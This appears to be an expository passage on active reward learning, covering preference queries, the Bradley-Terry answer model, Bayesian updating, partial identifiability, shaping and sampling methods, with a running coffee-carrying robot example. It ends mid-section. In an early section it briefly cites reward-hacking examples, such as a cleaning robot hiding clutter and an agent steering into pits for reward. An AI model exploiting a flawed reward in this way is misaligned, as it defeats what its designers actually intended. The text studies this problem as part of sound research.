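# Finding the True Reward Function in a Very Large Set of Candidates by Asking Questions

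## Finding a reward by asking questions

Active reward learning is a family of methods in which a computer program asks a person questions to learn what they want. Each answer makes some guesses about the person's wishes more probable and others less so. Each guess is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state, action or outcome according to how good it is for the person. The program can use a reward function to choose its behaviour by planning, or by reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error training towards a high total reward. Researchers developed these methods mainly in robotics, where the program usually shows a person two ways of doing a task and asks which is better. They have since applied the methods to language models.

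### Why people do not simply write the reward down

Writing a reward function by hand is hard. Even specialists in reinforcement learning usually do it by trial and error, as Shi and Knox (2026) note in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the usual cycle, in which a designer writes a reward function, trains a program on it, watches what the program does, and edits the function to remove whatever incentive caused the unwanted behavior.

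The trouble arises because training follows the reward as written. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and so could push things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. A traffic controller rewarded for average speed could learn to block the on-ramps of a motorway. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, a simulated agent moves around a world with pits. To show students what a badly written reward does, the tool's makers deliberately set the reward for falling into a pit at +20, though anything above about 7.8 would have had the same effect. The best possible behaviour under this reward is to walk to the nearest pit and end there. The learning algorithm worked correctly and found this behaviour in all ten runs.

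A person could instead show the robot what to do. But Biyik, Anari and Sadigh point out in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) that steering an arm with many joints through a good demonstration is difficult, and that people cannot reliably score a single run of behaviour either. Saying which of two runs is better is easier. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared workload ratings from two groups of twelve people. The first group had guided a robot arm by hand, and the second had answered comparison questions. Physical demand averaged 31.7 in the first group and 3.8 in the second. The gap in overall workload was smaller, 24.2 against 17.4, and could have been due to chance, so the clear reduction is in physical effort.

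A comparison gives the program less information than a demonstration does. A demonstration supplies an action for every moment of the task, whereas the answer to a comparison is a single choice between two options, so it matters a lot which comparisons the program asks for.

### The terms and two formulas

One of the tasks that Merker and colleagues used will serve as the running example. A robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a table with a laptop on it, and a person sits nearby. A *trajectory* is one complete run of behaviour, a sequence of states and actions; here it is one particular path of the arm. *Features* are measurable aspects of a trajectory, such as the distance from the laptop, the distance from the person and how upright the cup stays. *Weights* are the numbers that fix how much each feature counts. In the simplest and commonest kind of reward function, the reward is the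 weighted sum of the features:

R(trajectory) = w · features = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Suppose there are three features, each on a scale from 0 (bad) to 1 (good): uprightness of the cup, clearance from the laptop, and clearance from the person. Path A stays far from the laptop but passes close to the person, so its features are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Path B passes close to the laptop but stays far from the person, so its features are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7. Someone who cares mostly about the laptop might have weights 1, 4 and 1. With those weights, path A has a reward of 1 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 4.3, and path B has a reward of 2.8.

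A weighted sum is less restrictive than it seems, because the designer can make the features themselves as complicated as they like. But it cannot represent a preference about something no feature measures. If the person hates the noise of the motors and noise is not one of the features, every choice of weights will be wrong to some degree.

The *candidate set* is all the reward functions that remain possible, which for a weighted sum means all the weights that remain possible. A *query* is a question to the person, most often which of two trajectories is better. People do not answer like calculators, so the program also needs an *answer model*: the probability of each answer, supposing that a given candidate is the true reward. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things by paired comparison:

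P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

For the laptop-minded person, the difference in reward is 4.3 − 2.8 = 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 0.82 for choosing path A. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction. This is the simplest case of reward functions that we can't tell apart from the person's answers. Multiplying all the weights by ten keeps the ranking of trajectories but makes the predicted answers almost certain, so the size of the weights also measures how consistently the person chooses.

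Finally, the *belief* is a probability for each candidate. It is what the program carries from one question to the next.

### Once around the loop

Suppose the coffee task has four candidate reward functions, each with simple weights for the cup, laptop and person, in that order. Nothing favours any candidate at the start, so each has a probability of 25%. The program shows paths A and B, and the person picks B, which leaves the person more room.

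The belief now changes by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a candidate ∝ old probability × probability of the answer under that candidate

where the sign ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the "person first" candidate the product is 0.25 × 0.82, or about 0.204. The four products add up to 0.5, and 0.204 divided by 0.5 is 0.41. The second query then sets a path that keeps the cup level but runs close to the person (features 0.9, 0.5, 0.3) against one that tilts the cup and stays clear of the person (0.4, 0.5, 0.8). The person picks the second path, and the same calculation runs again from the updated belief.

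| Candidate (weights) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability of answering "B" | Belief after first answer | Belief after second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup first (4, 1, 1) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 25% | 8% |
| Laptop first (1, 4, 1) | 4.3 | 2.8 | 0.18 | 9% | 8% |
| Person first (1, 1, 4) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.82 | 41% | 61% |
| All equal (2, 2, 2) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.50 | 25% | 23% |

The program can now ask another question, or stop and plan the arm's movements using what it has learned. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposes stopping once the expected value of another question no longer outweighs the burden of asking it.

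No candidate's probability has dropped to zero. A person who cares mostly about the laptop would still choose path B about one time in five, so the answer makes that candidate less likely but doesn't rule it out. In Shi and Knox's method, by contrast, each answer removes every set of weights that disagrees with it, so the region of remaining weights shrinks. This method needs no assumption about probabilities, but a single wrong answer can permanently remove the true reward.

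The starting belief need not give every candidate the same probability. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) begins with demonstrations and uses questions to refine what they suggest. But demonstrations can mislead about features the teacher neglected, and the first few questions then go towards correcting those errors. Merker and colleagues therefore kept the belief for features the teacher had taught well, reset it for the neglected ones, and held the weights of features irrelevant to the task close to zero. In simulation, this raised the robot's reward by 13.0% after five questions, averaged over 20 set-ups, and by 11.3% after ten. The starting point can also be a hand-written reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trains a program on such a reward, has people compare its behaviour with that of a reference program,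 and corrects the reward only where it was wrongly high. On benchmarks designed to provoke exploitation of a faulty reward, this did substantially better than learning a reward from scratch.

### Entropy, bits and twenty questions

Comparing questions requires a measure of how uncertain a belief is. The standard measure is entropy, which is usually explained with the game of twenty questions. One player picks an object, and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions. If all the objects are equally likely and every question halves the number remaining, twenty questions are enough to identify one object among 2²⁰, a little over a million. Each of these questions removes one bit of entropy, which is the uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. The entropy of a choice among a million equally likely objects is therefore about twenty bits.

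When some objects are likelier than others, the entropy H is lower:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

with the sum running over all the objects. Four objects with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits, against 2 bits for four equally likely ones. The saving is real: a player who asks about the likeliest object first, then the next likeliest, needs 1.75 questions on average. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2017), in *Twenty (simple) questions*, state the general result. No strategy can need fewer than H questions on average, and the best strategy always needs fewer than H + 1.

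For rewards, the objects are the candidates. In the coffee example, the entropy of the belief started at 2 bits, fell to 1.84 after the first answer and to 1.52 after the second. The first answer reduced the entropy by only 0.16 bits, though a yes/no answer can provide up to one bit, because two of the four candidates rated the paths equally and gave each answer a 50% chance, while the other two gave their more likely answer a probability of only 82%. The *information gain* of a query is the number of bits by which its answer is expected to reduce the entropy. For the first query it is also 0.16, since either answer would reduce the entropy by the same amount.

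The guarantee of H + 1 does not carry over to preference questions, because it relies on the second player in the parlour game being able to ask about any group of objects and always getting a true answer. A preference question can only divide the candidates by how they rank two trajectories that the robot could perform, and the person sometimes errs. The entropy is still a lower bound on the expected number of two-way answers, so identifying one of a million equally likely candidates takes at least about twenty on average.

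### Where the method comes from

Statisticians were choosing which observations to make long before robots asked people what they wanted. The purpose of experimental design, as V. V. Fedorov put it in 1972, is to get a required precision for the least cost. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* starts its chapter on elicitation (finding out what people want by questioning them) from this tradition. Its first example is an exam. In a standard model of test-taking, a question reveals most about a student who has an even chance of getting it right, and very little about one who is bound to get it right or wrong.

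*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, by Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), brought the idea into robotics in its present form. Their program learned how a person wanted a simulated car to drive. It generated pairs of trajectories that the car could physically follow, and picked the pair that would remove the most volume from a continuous set of candidate weights. It approached the right reward faster than versions that did not choose their questions or did not generate them, and the group then tried the method with real people. Much of the later work fixed weaknesses in this method. *Asking Easy Questions* found that maximizing the volume removed tends to produce two trajectories that a person can hardly tell apart, and used information gain as the criterion instead. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, gathered the variants in a software library with interchangeable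 parts for the belief, the answer model and the choice of query.

Work on neural networks developed separately. Shi and Knox credit Christiano and colleagues (2017) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) with popularising reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a program's outputs guide its training. These models can have billions of parameters, too many for the exact calculations that work for a handful of weights. The Stanford course teaches one way around this, active direct preference optimization, which treats the language model as a weighted sum of the features in its last layer. With this approximation, choosing the next comparison involves the same mathematics as it does for the robot arm.

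### Asking as you go, or collecting everything first

Most machine learning works from a fixed set of data. To learn preferences this way, researchers write a list of comparisons, have people answer all of them, and fit a reward to the answers. Earlier answers can't change later questions. In the coffee example, two answers made "laptop first" and "cup first" unlikely, leaving doubt mostly between "person first" and "all equal". An active program can immediately ask questions that distinguish those two, whereas a fixed list may still contain twenty more questions about laptops.

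Choosing each question based on earlier answers takes time, because the program has to update its belief and search for the next query while the person waits. Participants in an earlier robotics study complained about the wait, according to Biyik and colleagues. Asking one question at a time also prevents several people with the same preferences from answering in parallel. As a compromise, Biyik and colleagues ask questions in batches and update the belief between batches. Larger batches mean less waiting but more questions in total, because the later questions in a batch cannot benefit from the answers to the earlier ones. A good batch also has to trade some informativeness for variety, because the ten most informative queries tend to be near-copies of one another, and one answer would make the other nine redundant.

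## Deciding how exactly the reward must be known

A program that asks preference questions can usually narrow the candidates only to a set of reward functions that all predict the same answers, however many questions it asks. Whether the differences within this set matter depends on what the program will use the reward for, so it makes sense to decide on the use before choosing any questions.

### Rewards that no comparison can separate

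Suppose a robot arm can take two paths of three steps each, and the reward of a path is the sum of the rewards of its steps. The left path earns 1, 2 and 0, which makes 3. The right path earns 0, 1 and 1, which makes 2. If we add 5 to the reward of every step, the totals become 18 and 17, so the left path is still ahead by 1 and the predicted answers stay the same. The difference is only preserved when the paths have the same number of steps. If the right path had a fourth step worth 0 before the addition, its new total would be 22, which is more than the left path's 18.

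Multiplying every reward by 10 instead gives totals of 30 and 20. A person who never makes a mistake still picks the left path, so we can't learn the scale of the reward from error-free answers. We can learn it if the person's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the scale then determines how consistent those answers are.

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, define the *compatible reward set* as all the reward functions that give the right probability for every possible comparison. Write P(τ ≻ τ′) for the probability that the person prefers trajectory τ to trajectory τ′, and u_r(τ) for the total reward of τ under the reward function r. Let g be the function that turns a difference in total reward into a probability. Then:

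compatible reward set = { r : P(τ ≻ τ′) = g(u_r(τ) − u_r(τ′)) for every pair τ, τ′ }

For the Bradley-Terry model, g is the formula given earlier. For error-free answers, g is 0 when the difference is negative, 1 when it is positive and ½ when it is zero. The candidate set shrinks as answers come in, but no number of answers can distinguish between the members of the compatible set.

How much of the reward the answers leave undetermined depends on the answer model. In Drago and colleagues' setting, all trajectories have the same number of steps, and the program may show any sequence of states and actions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a different constant to the reward at each step, say 5 at the first and −2 at the second, doesn't change the answer probabilities, because every trajectory passes through each step exactly once. No other change to the reward leaves them all the same,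 so a ten-step task leaves ten arbitrary constants.

Error-free answers leave much more undetermined, because they reveal only the order of the outcomes. For example, three outcomes might be worth 3, 2 and 0 under one reward and 3, 1 and 0 under another. Both rewards put the outcomes in the same order. But the robot might have to choose between a safe path, which always leads to the middle outcome, and a risky one with an even chance of the best or the worst. The risky path is worth 1.5 on average under either reward, so the robot should take the safe path under the first reward and the risky path under the second. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy answers can reveal more than error-free ones, because the frequency of the person's mistakes shows how large a difference is.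 This requires that the mistakes follow the assumed formula and that there are enough repeated answers to measure their frequency.

The definition also assumes that the answers are based on some reward function. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, drop this assumption and allow a person to find two trajectories incomparable. They approximate the preferences with several numerical scores per trajectory instead of one, but finding the smallest number of scores that suffices is computationally hard.

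### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described another change to a reward that leaves the best behaviour the same. Potential-based shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s, and adds a bonus for moving to states of higher potential:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay.

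Suppose that γ is 1 and the arm carries the cup from a shelf to the table, either over the laptop or past the person. Suppose also that the potential is 5 over the laptop and 0 everywhere else. This adds 5 to the reward for moving from the shelf to the laptop and subtracts 5 from the reward for moving from the laptop to the table. The total for the complete run is unchanged, so we can't detect the added potential by comparing the two complete runs. We can detect it by comparing two half-finished runs, because the total for the one that stops over the laptop still includes the extra 5.

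Skalse and colleagues give the general rule that, over n steps of a run from state s₀ to state sₙ, shaping changes the total reward by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). In a complete run, only −Φ(s₀) is left, because final states have zero potential (and if the run never ends, discounting shrinks the first term to zero). If all runs start in the same state, this change is the same for every complete run, so comparing them cannot detect it. Comparing runs that start in different states can reveal the shaping if those states have different potentials.

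Shaping does no harm as long as the program uses the learned reward in the same environment it learned it in. In any state s, shaping lowers the long-run value of every action by the same Φ(s), so the best action stays the same.

### What each kind of data can settle

This problem, in which even unlimited data would leave several rewards possible, is called partial identifiability. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a simple test for whether it matters. Data are good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. The table applies this test to the main kinds of data, using results from Skalse and colleagues and from Skalse and Abate. A *policy* is a rule that selects an action in each state. "Noisy" means that the errors follow the assumed formula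 exactly.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains open | Settles the best policy in the same environment? | Settles the ranking of all policies there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations that show every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes | No, except in trivial cases |
| Noisy demonstrations | Shaping; how an action's average reward is split among its possible outcomes | Yes | Yes |
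| Error-free comparisons of complete runs | At least the scale, and shaping with equal potential at all starting states | Not always | Not always |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of runs, of any length | Nothing about steps that can occur | Yes | Yes |
| Choices between gambles over complete runs | The scale, and shaping with equal potential at all starting states | Yes | Yes |

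No kind of data can determine the reward for steps that can never occur. Data from complete runs also can't determine the reward in states that no run can reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis of noisy demonstrations to continuous states and actions and similarly finds that, in a fixed environment, the reward is known only up to shaping and changes in places the demonstrator never visits.

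Comparing pieces of any length also determines the added constants, because a single step can be compared with no step. Drago and colleagues compare only trajectories of equal length, which excludes this comparison, so the ten constants in their ten-step task remain undetermined.

### Four possible targets

The most demanding goal is to learn the weights themselves. Weights are easy to inspect. Someone can read, for example, that clearance from the person counts four times as much as clearance from the laptop, and object. But comparisons can determine the weights only if the features vary independently. In paths A and B from the coffee example, the clearances from the laptop and the person add up to 1. If this were true of every path over the table, the weights (1, 4, 1) and (1, 3, 0) would predict the same answers, even though the person's space matters under the first set of weights and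 not under the second.

A less demanding target is the reward's ranking of trajectories or policies. This is useful when the program will train on the reward and may not find the best policy. Training then has to choose between imperfect policies, and a reward that is right only about the best one could lead it to choose a worse one. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards rank all policies in an environment alike exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, a positive scale factor, and changes that keep the average reward of every action the same.

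Often the program needs only the best policy in one environment, which takes much less information. Suppose the answers in the coffee example have ruled out every candidate except "person first" (1, 1, 4) and "all equal" (2, 2, 2). The robot can take any of the four paths that appeared in the two queries. C is the level path from the second query, and D is the tilted one.

| Path | Reward under "person first" | Reward under "all equal" |
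|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| C | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| D | 4.1 | 3.4 |

Path B is among the best under "all equal" and only 0.1 below the best under "person first". The program still hasn't identified the right reward, but another question could improve its choice by at most 0.1. Some rules for choosing queries use this directly, so the program asks only about uncertainty that affects its decision.

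The fourth target is good behaviour in new environments, where the remaining doubt about the reward can lead the robot to choose the worse path. Suppose the robot moves to a room with only two paths. Path E tilts the cup but gives the person plenty of space (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and path F keeps the cup level, stays far from the laptop and passes nearer to the person (0.9, 0.9, 0.4). Under "person first", E scores 4.3 and F scores 3.4. Under "all equal", E scores 3.2 and F scores 4.4. Whichever path the robot takes, it may lose about 1 point of reward.

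Drago and colleagues argue for identifying the whole compatible set mainly because a reward that is accurate only where the best policy goes, which is all the usual methods of learning from preferences need, may fail when the environment changes slightly or another robot uses it. They also cite safety and the ability to interpret the reward. They acknowledge that identifying the whole set requires more questions. By contrast, Skalse and colleagues argue that a unique reward is often unnecessary, because all the rewards that fit the data may lead to the same decision.

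Transfer is difficult when the data are demonstrations. Suppose the arm sets the cup on the coaster half the time and on the bare table the other half. The demonstrations show only that this action is worth 1 on average. The two outcomes could be worth 1 each, or 2 and 0, or 10,001 and −9,999. If a better gripper raises the chance of hitting the coaster to 51%, the average stays at 1 in the first case but rises to 201 in the last. Skalse and Abate prove that any data that leave this ambiguity allow the largest possible error after any change, however small, in how actions lead to outcomes. The same holds for data that can't reveal shaping when the discount factor changes, because the bonuses no longer cancel.

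These are worst cases, and they require rewards that can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action. A learning method that favours moderate rewards would be unlikely to pick 10,001 and −9,999. Comparing trajectories also avoids the coaster problem because the person sees where the cup lands, but it provides no information about outcomes that couldn't occur in the original environment. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments, because different kinds of data from a single environment mostly leave the same questions about the reward unanswered.

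If a robot will do only one job in one kitchen, it is reasonable to learn just enough about the reward to find the best policy. Learning more than that is most justified when the reward will be reused or when people need to check it.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

The straight-line distance between the values of two rewards is a misleading measure of how much they differ. Skalse and Abate point out that multiplying a reward by a thousand gives one that is far from the original, yet ranks all policies identically. A tiny reward is also close to its negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

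For rewards that are weighted sums, a simple remedy is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights:

cosine = (w · w′) / (|w| |w′|)

where |w| is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the weights have the same proportions, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It ignores scale and is easy to compute when a simulated answerer supplies the true weights. But it takes no account of which trajectories are possible. The weights (1, 4, 1) and (1, 3, 0) have a cosine of 0.97, although on the table where the clearances always add up to 1 they are equivalent.

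EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) works for rewards of any form. It first removes the effect of shaping from both rewards, then measures how strongly the remaining values correlate over a chosen set of steps. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a correlation, so rewards that differ only in these ways or by shaping have a distance of zero. The result depends on the chosen steps and their weights.

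*Regret* measures the consequences directly, as the reward, according to the true reward function, that the program loses by planning with another one. If "person first" is true and the program plans with "all equal", A and B tie in its plan, and taking A earns 2.5 instead of 4.1, a regret of 1.6. If "all equal" is true and the program plans with "person first", it takes D and loses 0.4. So regret, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on which of the two rewards is the true one. The weights of these two rewards seem close, with a cosine of 0.82, but whichever reward is true, planning with the other can lead the program to a path that the true reward rates lowest.

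Skalse and Abate developed a family of measures, called STARC (standardised reward comparison), that connect the distance between two rewards with regret. To compute one, they remove shaping and any differences that don't affect the average reward of an action, rescale both rewards to the same size, and measure the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. A small distance guarantees that the worst possible regret is small compared with the gap between the best and worst policies, and a large distance guarantees that some choice between policies would have a large regret. Both guarantees cover only the environment and discount factor used in the calculation.

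### Choosing one reward from those that remain

When several rewards fit the answers, the program still needs something to plan with. Most existing methods pick one more or less arbitrarily, often whichever the optimisation happens to reach. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the reward whose worst-case error is smallest:

robust choice = the r that minimises the maximum of d(r; r′) over all r′ in the compatible set

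where d(r; r′) is the error from using r when r′ is true. The error measure depends on the use: regret for planning, for instance, or the error in a predicted score for comparing policies.

They prove that the robust choice may lie outside the compatible set, so the program does best with a reward that has been ruled out. In their example, a driver who is late drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. The driver may always drive fast, or only when late. For a day with time to spare, the reward that fits the first explanation predicts 100 km/h and the reward that fits the second predicts 50. A reward that predicts 75 matches neither explanation, but it can't be wrong by more than 25 km/h, while either of the others could be wrong by 50.

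The coffee example works the same way. Averaging "person first" and "all equal" gives the weights (1.5, 1.5, 3), which match neither candidate. Path B scores highest with these weights, at 3.9, and choosing it loses at most 0.1 whichever candidate is true, compared with up to 0.4 when planning with "person first" and up to 1.6 when planning with "all equal".

The benefit of the robust choice depends on the error measure. If the measure behaves like an ordinary distance, the robust choice can at most halve the worst-case error, as it does for the driver. For planning, it can reduce the error by much more. A reward of zero everywhere is compatible with any demonstration of optimal behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. A program that planned with this reward could do anything. Planning with a reward that singles out the demonstrated behaviour would lose nothing in the same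 environment.

Lazzati and Metelli also ran a small simulation of a road with three kinds of object, whose true rewards were 0.7 for a ball, 0.1 for a square and 0.2 for a triangle. The task was to estimate, from six pieces of feedback, how much better it is to keep steering left than to keep steering right. The true difference was 0.39, but the feedback was compatible with anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust choice gave the midpoint, 0.20, which could be off by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate at either end of the range could be off by 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback didn't establish which policy was better, and a program that reported only the midpoint would hide this. The chosen reward also gave the square 0.48 and the triangle 0.02, the reverse of their true order. It was built to estimate one difference and would mislead anyone who inspected it for other purposes,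 so Lazzati and Metelli recommend computing a separate reward for each use.

Minimising the worst case ignores how probable each reward is. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) instead averages the compatible rewards, and derives formulas for this average when the data are demonstrations. A program that maintains a belief can weight the average by its probabilities, and planning with that average gives the highest expected reward. In the coffee example, the belief after the second answer still includes all four candidates. The average weights are (1.47, 1.47, 3.06), and the robot again takes path B. If the answers haven't fixed the scale, the program must first rescale the candidates to a common size, or those with the largest weights will dominate the average.

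## Holding a belief over a very large set of candidates

The belief in the coffee example is a list of four probabilities. Most tasks have too many possible reward functions to list, so the program has to store something smaller that lets it sample candidates in proportion to their probability. A few hundred samples can replace the list. Averaging their weights gives a reward to plan with, and averaging their predictions gives the probability of each answer to a possible question.

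### A finite list

The program can store the belief as a list, with one probability per candidate, and update every probability by Bayes' rule, as in the coffee example. This method is exact, and it works even for candidates that have nothing in common, such as goals a language model wrote in words.

If a reward has eight weights and each can take ten values, there are 10⁸ candidates. Their probabilities take up about 800 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can update them in about a second. Choosing a question is much slower, because the program has to go through all the candidates for every question it considers. Biyik and colleagues choose from pools of 500,000 queries, so going through all the candidates for each query would take 5 × 10¹³ predictions before each question. With twelve weights, there are 10¹² candidates, and their probabilities take up 8 terabytes.

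### Why structure matters more than number

The eight-weight reward has 10⁸ candidates, but the belief about them has only eight dimensions. Each candidate is a point in an eight-dimensional space, and an answer changes the probabilities of all the points by one simple rule. Write ψ for the features of the chosen trajectory minus the features of the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the belief after n answers is:

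belief(w) ∝ prior(w) × 1/[1 + exp(−w · ψ₁)] × … × 1/[1 + exp(−w · ψₙ)]

where the prior is the belief before any answers. After 20 answers, the program only has to keep 20 lists of eight numbers, 160 in all, to work out exactly how much more probable one candidate is than another.

If each weight could take 100 values instead of ten, there would be 10¹⁶ candidates, but the same 160 numbers would describe the belief. The finer grid adds very little because neighbouring candidates make almost the same predictions. With 1,000 independent random draws, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most 1.6 percentage points, however many candidates there are.

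A list of 10⁸ unrelated goals has no such structure, so we learn nothing about the other goals when we find that one is improbable. A later section describes a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. No computer could list that many, so any method for holding a belief over them must rely on structure.

### Drawing weights with Metropolis-Hastings

The formula above gives the belief only up to a constant. Finding the constant would require adding up all the candidates. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm avoids this, because it only needs the ratio between the probabilities of two candidates, as the University of Helsinki's *Chapter 6 Markov chain Monte Carlo basics* explains. It takes a random walk through the weights that spends more time where the belief is high:

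1. Start from any permitted weights w.
2. Propose new weights w′ by adding a random number to each weight, for example from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.
3. Compute the ratio r = belief(w′) / belief(w). If w′ is outside the permitted range, r is 0.
4. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1. If u is less than r, move to w′. Otherwise stay at w.
5. Record the current weights, even if they have not changed, and go back to step 2.

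In the coffee example, suppose each weight can be anything from 0 to 5, with all values equally likely at first. The person first chose B over A, so ψ₁ is (0, −0.5, 0.5), and then chose the tilted path D over the level path C, so ψ₂ is (−0.5, 0, 0.5). At the weights (2, 2, 2), each answer has a probability of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. The program proposes (1.6, 1.5, 2.7), where the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.63 and the product is 0.41. The ratio is 1.64, so the program moves. Next it proposes (2.4, 1.8, 2.1), where the product is 0.25 and the ratio is 0.61. If u is 0.72, the program stays and records (1.6, 1.5, 2.7) again. Over a long run, the recorded weights average about (2.1, 2.1, 3.3), which is useful for checking a new implementation.

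The program should work with logarithms, because a product of many probabilities soon becomes too small for the computer to represent. Step 4 then compares log u with log belief(w′) − log belief(w). The program should also discard the early part of the walk, which depends on the starting point, and keep only every tenth record or so, since successive records are similar.

Step 3 assumes that a proposal from w to w′ is as likely as the reverse. If it isn't, the ratio needs a correction, which *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) applies to rewards:

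r = [belief(w′) / g(w′ | w)] / [belief(w) / g(w | w′)]

where g(w′ | w) is the chance of proposing w′ from w. In that work the proposals come from the prior, which therefore cancels out of the ratio. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, similarly draw each proposal from the whole permitted set. They learn how much a user of a language model cares about qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Proposals of this kind need no step size, but once the belief is narrow most of them land on improbable weights and the walk rarely moves. Oh and colleagues discard the first 50,000 steps.

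Most of the robotics work uses adaptive Metropolis, which adjusts its proposals to the spread of the weights recorded so far. Bıyık and colleagues draw 1,000 samples this way. To speed up sampling, they replace the Bradley-Terry probability with min(1, exp(w · ψ)). A candidate that scores the chosen trajectory at least as high as the other then keeps all its probability, and one that scores it 1 point lower keeps 37%. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) also uses adaptive Metropolis. Samples are the standard way to hold a belief in APReL, the software library by Bıyık and colleagues.

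After a new answer, the program could keep its old samples and change their weights in the average. But if each answer rules out half of the samples, only about one in 1,000 is left after ten answers, so the program has to run the walk again to get new ones. In Biyik and colleagues' tests, sampling and searching for the next question together took between 36 and 146 seconds per question. Choosing questions in batches of ten reduced this to about 3 seconds, partly because the batch method chose from a ready-made pool.

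The walk can also get stuck if the belief has several separate peaks. This doesn't happen with a single weighted sum and an even starting belief, but it can when the program models several people with different rewards at once. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) compared one walk of 2,000 steps with 100 walks of 20 steps on a two-peaked belief. The last points of the short walks covered the two peaks much more evenly than the long walk did. The main weakness of this representation is its dependence on handcrafted features.

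### Gaussian processes

Suppose a person wants the arm to pass at a medium distance, preferring 50 cm to both 20 cm and 90 cm. No single weight on distance can produce both preferences. A designer who foresaw this could add a feature for it, but a Gaussian process can learn the preference without one, because it assumes only that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards.

The program stores an estimated reward for each trajectory it has shown, together with a table of covariances, which fix how much learning about one trajectory changes the estimate for another. The starting covariances come from a formula called a kernel. Bıyık uses a version of:

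k(Φ, Φ′) = exp(−ϑ × |Φ − Φ′|²)

where Φ and Φ′ are the features of two trajectories and ϑ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Because comparisons can't reveal an added constant, Bıyık also fixes the reward of one reference trajectory at zero.

The belief is no longer exactly Gaussian after a choice between two trajectories, so the program approximates it with a Gaussian. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable rewards given all the answers and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature at that peak. Suppose the difference in reward between two trajectories starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After one Bradley-Terry answer, the most probable difference is 0.40 and the variance is 0.81. The estimates for similar trajectories also shift, but by less. Expectation propagation, an alternative, is more accurate but slower.

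The belief update is exact when the answer is a sum of rewards plus Gaussian noise, such as a numerical rating of a trajectory. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) uses this and models comparisons the same way.

The covariance table has two rows and two columns for every comparison. A hundred comparisons need a table of 40,000 numbers, which is easy to handle, but 10,000 comparisons need 400 million, and the time to invert the table grows with the cube of its width. The number of features is a tighter limit because, with many features, most trajectories are unlike any that the person has judged, and the estimate for those trajectories reverts to its starting value. Bıyık assumes a small number of features, but gives the amount of computation as the reason. For large sets of trajectories, Bıyık updates the belief only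 at a random subset in each round. Lindner and colleagues switch to a neural network for their large tasks.

### Neural networks, ensembles and dropout

A neural network can learn its own features from the robot's states or from images. But even a small network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has about 5,400 parameters, and a Gaussian belief over them would need a covariance matrix with 29 million entries. Sampling the belief with a random walk also works poorly in so many dimensions, because large steps almost always land on improbable parameters and small steps take very long to explore the distribution.

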